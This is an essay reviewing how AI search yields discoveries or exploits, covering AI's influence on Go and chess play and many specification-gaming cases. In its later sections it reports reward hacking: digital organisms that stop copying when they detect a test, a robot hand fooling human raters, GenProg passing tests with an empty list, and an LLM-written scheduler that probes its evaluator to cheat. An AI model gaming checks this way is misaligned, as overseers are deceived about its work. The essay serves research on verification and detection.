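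tuesdaybornwhale, in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, rejects all of these tests. The author is a competitive Go player who studies with AI, and argues that Go players memorise corners and sides, not whole boards. A game can therefore be new as a whole while every part of it is familiar. In one of the author's own practice games, the position became new at move 7, but by move 36 neither player had made a move that they had not memorised in its local setting. Early in a game, there are also often more than ten moves that KataGo rates about equally, so a player who avoids its first choice may still be playing from memory.

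The same objection weakens the test with 600,000 added moves. At 60 moves a game, they make up about 10,000 games. If players choose from 20 popular patterns in each of four corners, there are 160,000 combinations, even ignoring the order of play. Players could copy every corner from a program and still produce a board that appears in none of those games.

In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) counted how often professional Go players used each sequence of eight alternating moves in a corner between 2003 and 2021. The sequence that became the most popular after AI arrived had hardly ever appeared before, but soon made up 18.7 per cent of the total. The combined share of the four most common sequences rose from between 8 and 13 per cent to as much as 37 per cent.

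Another measure, the sum of the squares of all the shares, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. If all patterns were equally common, these figures would correspond to 200 patterns before AI and 20 after it. Professional games thus became more novel compared with past games and more similar to each other.

The strongest players converged the most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 per cent of those used by the top tenth of players and 52.6 per cent of those used by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that better players understand the programs' ideas more fully, but it could equally mean that they spend more time studying with the programs or copy them more accurately.

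The most serious part of tuesdaybornwhale's objection concerns the later stages of the game. A game lasts about 240 moves if neither player resigns, and the first 60 rarely decide it. The 2023 study stopped at move 60 because an earlier analysis by a related team had found no improvement after that point. The separate team's 2021 study covered 750,990 moves, but only 30 per game, so it does not show whether later play improved. Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages. If the extra thinking time has not produced better moves there, it is hard to argue that players have learned general lessons from AI.

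Players could have improved at later moves without it showing in win rates, though. According to tuesdaybornwhale's own computer, changing White's compensation by one point on an empty board moves White's chance of winning from 44 to 60 per cent. The same point makes almost no difference in a game that one player has nearly won. If better openings now keep games closer at move 60, a later mistake of the same size would reduce a player's chance of winning by more than it used to, and the measured quality of play could stay flat even while players made smaller mistakes. Measuring mistakes in points would help to show whether this has happened.

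The data therefore support tuesdaybornwhale's doubts about players' understanding more than they support the claim that AI has had a minimal impact. Professionals abandoned corner sequences that their teachers had trusted, and better openings are a real improvement even when players memorise them. It is easier to see why a move is good after a program has shown it than to find the next one. A reader of *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* compares this to checking a mathematical proof, which is usually much easier than writing it. Another reader recommends playing a whole game without help and only then comparing each move with the program's choice.

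### What players say they learned

Morse uses KataGo in a similar way. He guesses that a different move would gain half a point, finds that KataGo estimates it loses three, and tries to work out why. He thinks the main lesson of AI was that a player can abandon any standard sequence halfway if the rest of the board makes another move more valuable. That lesson is a general principle, but memorising sequences still helps. Shin played a famously complicated corner sequence correctly in his second game against KataGo because he had learned the answers from the program beforehand.

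Players disagree about how well they understand AI moves. In *AI is rewiring how the world’s best Go players think*, Graham quotes Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, who says that the best players have not yet worked out the general principles behind these moves. Lee Sedol is more optimistic. He said at a conference in September 2026 that understanding about three of every ten moves an AI suggests is enough to reach the top rank (장, 2026, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*). He added that after years of study players understand much more, and have begun to play a human kind of Go again.

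Lee also said he would now need a handicap against Shin Jin-seo, and attributed the difference to AI. Lee and Nam know the game extremely well, but these are estimates, and neither offers a way to count the moves a player understands. Shin does not accept everything the programs suggest. Morse says that Shin, in commentaries on his own championship games, sometimes identifies a KataGo recommendation as an error and gives a move he thinks is better.

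### Looking for ideas inside AlphaZero

Go players have had to guess the ideas behind the programs' moves from the moves alone. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead looked for new chess ideas inside AlphaZero's neural network and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. The team represented a concept as another list, v, of the same length. They took positions from AlphaZero's games and compared the line of play that its search preferred with a worse line it had also considered. Let z⁺ and z⁻ be the network's numbers after t moves of the better and worse lines. The computer then solves:

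minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t.

The product v·z measures how strongly the concept is present. The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strong throughout the better line as in the worse one, and the team reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in v, leaves most of those values at zero, so the concept involves few parts of the network. The constraint as written would be satisfied if v contained only zeros, so a working version must also require some minimum difference in v·z between the two lines.

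To find advanced ideas, the team used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. One version was rated 75 Elo points higher, enough to score about 61 per cent against the other. The method still produced many concepts that were familiar or applied to only one position, so the team filtered them twice.

The first filter tested whether a concept was teachable. For each concept, the team found other positions where the same v separated good lines from bad. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained it to match the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy of the earlier version on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The copy trained on the concept improved more, even on the random positions.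 This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

The second filter tested novelty. The team recorded the network's numbers for positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games, and extracted a set of basic patterns from each. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's patterns than from the human ones, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts.

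The second test compares games and does not measure what people know. An idea may be rare in human games because it is risky or takes too long to calculate. The filter would count that idea as new even if a grandmaster already understood it.

### Four grandmasters take the test

The Lichess post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* identifies the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all held world championship titles of some kind. Schut and colleagues gave each player three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. The players first tried to find the best moves. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, which included sample lines but no name or description of the concept, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

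| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, for which Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because these changes and the net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error across concepts of at least 0.32. The gain is still unlikely to be pure luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

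In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square from which it helps control the centre. AlphaZero first put it on g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance left Black's king less protected. A few moves later, this made it worth giving up White's queen for just a knight and a bishop. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles based on this concept and two of the next four.

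Chess players have long provoked weaknesses and sacrificed queens. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero's novelty lies in how it combines such ideas and in which positions it uses them. One grandmaster called another of AlphaZero's plans useful but "not natural".

### A missing concept or a missed move?

The Lichess post questions how much the grandmasters learned about the concepts. Strong players often know an idea and notice it on the board, but reject it because they miss one critical move several turns later. AlphaZero calculates better, so it can determine that the idea works. In the bishop puzzle, a player might well think of provoking the pawn but miss the queen sacrifice that makes it worthwhile.

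This could explain many of the first wrong answers, but it does not easily explain the improvement. Studying a dozen puzzles should not make a world-class player much better at calculating, but it could encourage the player to examine strange moves for longer. Schut and colleagues recognise this possibility, though they think players at this level are less likely to be affected because they already look for hidden ideas. The puzzles given after study may also have been easier by chance.

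A comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero puzzles would have helped separate the effect of learning a concept from that of general practice. The team made this comparison for the network, by training one copy on random positions, but not for the players. If players improved only on puzzles involving a concept they had studied, and not on equally difficult puzzles involving others, that would be much better evidence that they had learned the concept. Giving them AlphaZero's calculations for several possible moves and asking them to choose would also reduce the effect of their own calculation. The experiment, which had four players and about a hundred answers in all, shows that such teaching may be possible, as its designers say.

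Learning a concept from examples also leaves people unable to put it into words. Krenn's group could state what it had learned from a strange experiment as a rule about graphs, which other physicists could then apply. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle by measuring its links to named chess ideas. They found links to space and recapturing pieces, but admit that these don't make clear what all the positions have in common. A grandmaster who learns such a concept from examples would have to teach it with examples too.

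### Where human concepts fade in a network

A program can develop some human concepts without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the numbers inside AlphaZero's network. Many of these concepts became predictable around the stage of training when the program's knowledge of openings grew rapidly.

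In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked at where such concepts appear in a different network, which has 18 layers and plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They chose six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are secure advanced squares for a knight. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a layer's numbers whether a position was an example of a concept.

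In the early layers, the best type of probe was right about 80 to 85 per cent of the time for the clearest concepts. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent (guessing would achieve 50 per cent). Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network moves from human-like to alien representations as it gets closer to choosing a move.

The team also used Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, so memorised openings are little use. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions. When the team trained the probes on ordinary chess and tested them on these positions, the best probe's accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84 to 72 per cent. The network also plays much worse at Chess960. These results suggest that the network relies partly on familiar arrangements of pieces, much as a Go player might rely on memorised corners.

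Probe accuracy may decline through the layers simply because the network's final task is to choose a move, so its later layers can discard information that earlier layers have already used. Similarly, a person who has decided where to put a knight no longer needs to think about why the square is secure. The later layers may also keep the concept in a form that these probes cannot detect. High accuracy in the early layers, which stay close to the raw board, may show only that the label can be predicted from the layout of the pieces. Testing a probe on the raw board would show how much the network adds.

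Researchers could test whether the later layers still use a human concept by altering the network's numbers for it in an early layer and seeing whether the chosen move changes. If the move changed as a chess player would expect, the concept would still be influencing the decision, even if no probe could find it at layer 15. Schut and colleagues found their candidates for new concepts in late layers of AlphaZero, so the later layers of a network may well contain ideas that people lack. But the fact that six familiar concepts fade in another network does not show that anything unfamiliar has replaced them.

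## How can one tell a discovery from a missing constraint?

A strange move, machine or pattern inside a network may turn out to be useless. People have to find out whether the output achieves the real goal and whether it breaks a requirement that nobody wrote down. The fusion controller's unusual use of the coils achieved the goal but also broke such a requirement. Several tests can help, but each misses some cases.

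### Score it with a measure the search never used

An optimiser exploits errors in its own score, so a separate measure should expose many of them. *DEI* (2026) describes a search that breeds small programs, called warriors, to fight each other. The researchers judge these warriors by how often they beat or tie with a fixed set of human-written warriors kept out of the search.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) compares 500 genuine answers with 500 that exploited a reward model. The reward model gave the two groups almost the same average score, 0.91 and 0.89, because the researchers had picked only high-scoring answers. A separate auditor, which used the reward model's internal numbers, gave the genuine answers 0.89 and the exploits 0.21. GPT-4, which saw only the text, gave the same groups 0.78 and 0.34.

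A score can be safe to optimise if its errors are small everywhere. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, prove that if the score is never more than ε away from the true value, the highest-scoring option is at most 2ε worse than the best one. If the largest error is 3 points, the winner's score might be 3 too high and the best option's 3 too low, so the winner could be up to 6 points worse. But people usually know how large the errors are only for options they have already tried, and strange outputs tend to lie far from those.

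A second measure also loses its value if the search can adapt to it. To stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, Charles Ofria timed each mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Lehman and colleagues report that the organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's inputs, which were always the same. After Ofria varied the inputs, the organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up copying, so some of them still passed the test.

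### Build it, move it or attack it

Building an output exposes it to conditions that a simulator may leave out. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put every atom at the same point in space, which no laboratory could do. The physicists corrected their model, but the next results were also impossible to build because they broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

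A working prototype shows only that a design works under the conditions in which it was tested. Testing it in a new environment is most informative when the change affects something the design may depend on. For example, moving the evolved radio to a room without computers would be a good test of where its signal came from, whereas moving it to a warmer room might reveal nothing about the source.

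An attack is the best test of a claim that a strategy is hard to beat. The attacker must be free to adapt, because KataGo's defences stopped old attacks but failed against new ones. A successful attack does not make the whole program unsound, since KataGo can lose to the ring attack and still recommend good openings.

### Add the suspected constraint

Researchers can also forbid the strange feature, run the search again and see how much the score falls. If it hardly falls, they can keep the rule. For example, DeepMind's controller still held the plasma after the team took away the coils that strained the reactor.

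A large fall in the score is harder to interpret. A rule that made the boat finish its race would lower its score but make it a better racer, so researchers need to measure performance on the real goal as well as the score. If both fall, the rule has removed something useful. If only the score falls, the extra points probably came from an exploit.

An extra rule can't improve the result of a perfect search, but it sometimes improves the result of a real one, which has limited time. Dharna and colleagues describe a case from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and a computer scores the results. The task was to find the largest possible set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three points on a line. The best programs treated certain rearrangements of a point's coordinates as equivalent. The researchers checked that the resulting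 set had the same symmetry, guessed that larger symmetric sets existed and restricted the search to those. This led to the largest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound on how large such sets can be.

### Explain it, or see whether it helps people

The FunSearch team's explanation was valuable because it predicted something nobody had found yet. A good explanation of an exploit can also make predictions. If the boat circles because its targets reappear, it should stop circling when they no longer reappear. An explanation therefore identifies what an output depends on, but people still have to decide whether that dependence is acceptable. Some outputs, such as Princeton's wireless chips, work well without any explanation of their parts.

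If people can copy a strategy, one more test is whether they do better with it. This takes time, and better results may have other causes. The strategy's popularity is weaker evidence still. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Noam Brown says huge bets have become much more common in high-stakes poker since Libratus used them, but he gives no figures on players' gains.

### Eight cases compared

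A dash in the table means that the accounts of the case report no clear evidence of that kind.

| Case | Separate measure | Built or moved | Attacked | Constraint added | Explanation | Use by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's move 37 | KataGo rates it sound | – | KataGo found no refutation | Other moves about as good | Partial | – |
| Libratus's huge bets | – | Won against professionals | Professionals studied its hands and lost | Smaller bets earn less in a simple model | Balanced ranges | Popular, gain unmeasured |
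| Ring attack on KataGo | Attacker loses to amateurs | Works on other programs if adapted | Retraining stopped the original | – | Programs misjudge rings | Beats programs, not people |
| Circling boat | Did not finish | – | – | – | Targets reappear | – |
| Humanoid sliding on its hips | – | – | – | Height rule prevents it | Nothing penalises sliding | – |
| Evolved radio | Unsteady signal | – | – | – | Picks up nearby computers | – |
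| Fusion controller's coils | Physicists feared damage | Worked for two seconds | – | Control still worked | – | Physicists declined it |
| Ten-dimensional entanglement | Physicists worked it out by hand | Related experiments worked | – | – | Graphs predicted new effects | Physicists extended it |

The boat needed only one test because anyone can see whether it finished. The sliding humanoid has the least support, and the entanglement result has the most, since laboratories confirmed predictions that went beyond the original design.

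### Ordinary-looking exploits

Strangeness cannot replace these tests. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an unexpected strategy need not lead to an unacceptable outcome.

Exploits can also look normal. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, people watched pairs of video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the one in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

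GenProg, an evolutionary system for repairing faulty software, had to fix a program that sorted lists. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, and this passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. A person who glanced at the test results would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Strangeness can still help people decide what to check first. Suppose a search produces 1,000 outputs, including 50 exploits. If 30 of the exploits and 95 of the sound outputs look strange, a reviewer with time for 125 checks can examine every strange output and catch 30 exploits. Checking 125 outputs at random would catch about six. But the other 20 exploits would remain among the 875 ordinary-looking outputs, so the reviewer should save some checks for a random sample of those.

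### Testing a goalkeeper in NHL 26

Game testers make such judgements routinely. Electronic Arts uses human playtesters to look for unfair ways of beating the computer-controlled goalkeeper in its ice hockey game NHL 26, and they have to look again whenever developers change the game. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempt to automate the search.

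The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the goalkeeper alone. The attacker earned a reward for each goal, with extra rewards for bringing the puck closer to the net and for taking shots that the game rated as promising. To keep its strategies within human ability, they gave it the same kinds of controls as a human player, let it act only once every five frames and smoothed its stick movements.

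Twenty separate runs of ordinary training produced only two ways of scoring, a snapshot from the left in nine runs and a backhand from the right in eleven. The new method, RAID, trains attackers one after another. When an attacker stops improving, the software records the average position and most common type of shot over 100 goals. Later attackers earn nothing for scoring with the same type of shot from within two metres of that position. The software ignores any strategy that scores less than 10 per cent of the time.

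The researchers ran RAID from two random starts. In ten rounds, each run found the two original strategies and eight more. They let one run continue for 30 rounds, which took 48 hours on a single computer. By then 19 strategies had passed the 10 per cent mark, but only three of them came from the last 11 rounds.

When the researchers showed their first results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that playtesters had already found in hours-long sessions. The exploits still worked because the experiment used an outdated version of the game. These matches are good evidence that RAID can find problems that matter to testers. But Fuchs and colleagues do not say how many known exploits it missed, or how many of its other strategies the developers considered fair.

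The attackers also found ways to score without shooting. At first, the software recorded a strategy only when the attacker took a shot, so it could not exclude these goals from later rounds. Another attacker alternated between two shooting positions. About a third of its shots came from outside the two-metre circle around its average shooting position, so later attackers could still earn rewards for copying those shots.

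People still have to decide which strategies are exploits, because a goal counts in the game whether or not the designers approve of how it was scored. They also have to check repairs by hand. The two runs did not find exactly the same strategies, so an exploit could still work even if a new run doesn't find it. Rerunning an old attacker is also unreliable, because any small change in the goalkeeper's behaviour can make it fail.

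### Two ways to be wrong

A search returns exploits if it has too few constraints and discards discoveries if it has too many. How much evidence people should require depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

Suppose that using a sound output brings a benefit B, using a faulty one costs C, and the output has a probability p of being sound. Using it pays on average if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C/(B + C).

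If failure would do as much harm as success would do good, as might be true of a new opening in a friendly game of Go, the output must be more than 50 per cent likely to be sound to be worth using. If failure would do 99 times as much harm as success would do good, it must be more than 99 per cent likely to be sound. The fusion physicists could therefore reasonably reject a strategy even if the evidence for it would be more than enough to justify trying a new Go opening.

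Failures do less harm when results are tested somewhere safe, which is a reason to search with loose constraints and apply strict ones before use. A rule applied during the search may also remove valuable results without anyone learning of them. A KL penalty for departing from human behaviour has a similar effect, but it makes such departures less likely instead of excluding them.

*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a strict filter for cheating. The researchers asked a language model to write cloud scheduling algorithms. One of its programs searched the running software for the functions that would evaluate it, so that it could score several candidates and submit the best. Genuine algorithms reached about 0.01, while those that cheated usually exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above that. This was a reasonable way to clean the data, but it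 would also discard a genuine algorithm that beat the best known score by more than half.

Reading the code of any program above the limit would avoid that loss. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system in which a second AI agent reads every program that passes evaluation. Programs it suspects of cheating cannot become parents of later ones. This stops a successful cheat from spreading, but a false alarm also prevents any discoveries that might have descended from a legitimate program.

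### Keeping strange candidates for later

Some searches preserve unusual candidates on purpose. Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley (2011) describe in *Abandoning Objectives*, rewards candidates only for behaving differently from others. It scores a candidate x by:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviours most similar to the candidate's, among current candidates and an archive of earlier novel ones, and dist measures how much two behaviours differ. A high score means that even the candidate's nearest neighbours behave quite differently from it.

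Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in two mazes, measuring each robot's behaviour by where it ended up. Dead ends close to the goal trapped robots that were selected for getting near it. In the harder maze, selecting for closeness to the goal succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and random selection in 4. Novelty search, which did not score robots on their distance to the goal, succeeded in 39.

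Novelty search also needs constraints. It did much worse when the researchers removed two of the maze's walls, because robots could then keep scoring as novel by wandering off in new directions. Only 5 of 100 runs reached the goal, against 2 of 100 when the search selected for closeness to the goal.

A program can also exploit a reward for novelty. Peter Whidden trained a program to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens it had not seen before. It stayed in the first town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new images. Whidden raised the amount by which a screen had to differ to count as new, and the program began to explore.

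Quality-diversity search, the kind that found the sliding humanoid, again uses a measure of performance. According to *Quality Diversity* (2016), it aims to find the best example of every kind of behaviour, including kinds that perform poorly overall. Mouret and Clune (2015) describe a simple version, MAP-Elites, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses a performance measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. The computer divides the possible combinations of features into cells and fills some of them with random designs. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell, changes a copy of its design and measures the result. The new design goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a worse design.

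An odd robot therefore competes only with robots of similar height and weight. As *Diversified Residual Symbolic Regression* (2026) points out, people can then choose among the results without first turning all their preferences into objectives. For the lens more than 20 metres thick, a map with thickness as one feature could have shown engineers the best design found at each thickness. But someone would have had to think of thickness first. If the map had used only other features, every cell might have held a lens too thick to use.

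### What should people judge?

Dharna and colleagues conclude that a tendency to produce surprises can speed up science if researchers combine well-defined objectives, rigorous verification and human judgement. They consider experts vital for telling a breakthrough from an exploit. They also recognise that systems can fool people, that nobody can inspect everything by hand, and that a system might exploit an automated checker too.

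The cases support the call for verification but suggest a narrower role for human judgement. People have often been wrong about whether a strange output works. Commentators thought move 37 was a mistake, Krenn was convinced that a sound experiment must be wrong, and the people watching the robot hand thought it was grasping. Measurement was more reliable in each case. When a computer can check a mathematical proof, people mainly need to make sure that the statement it proves is the one they meant.

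Experts have been better at noticing when a high-scoring result breaks an unwritten requirement, as the fusion physicists did. Marc Schoenauer and his colleagues used evolutionary search to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions. The layouts scored very well on a standard geological measure, but they were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. An expert said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept them.

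The collection by Dharna and colleagues cannot show how reliably experts tell exploits from sound outputs, because it contains only exploits that somebody noticed. Researchers could measure this by giving experts a mix of known exploits and sound outputs and counting how many of each they reject.
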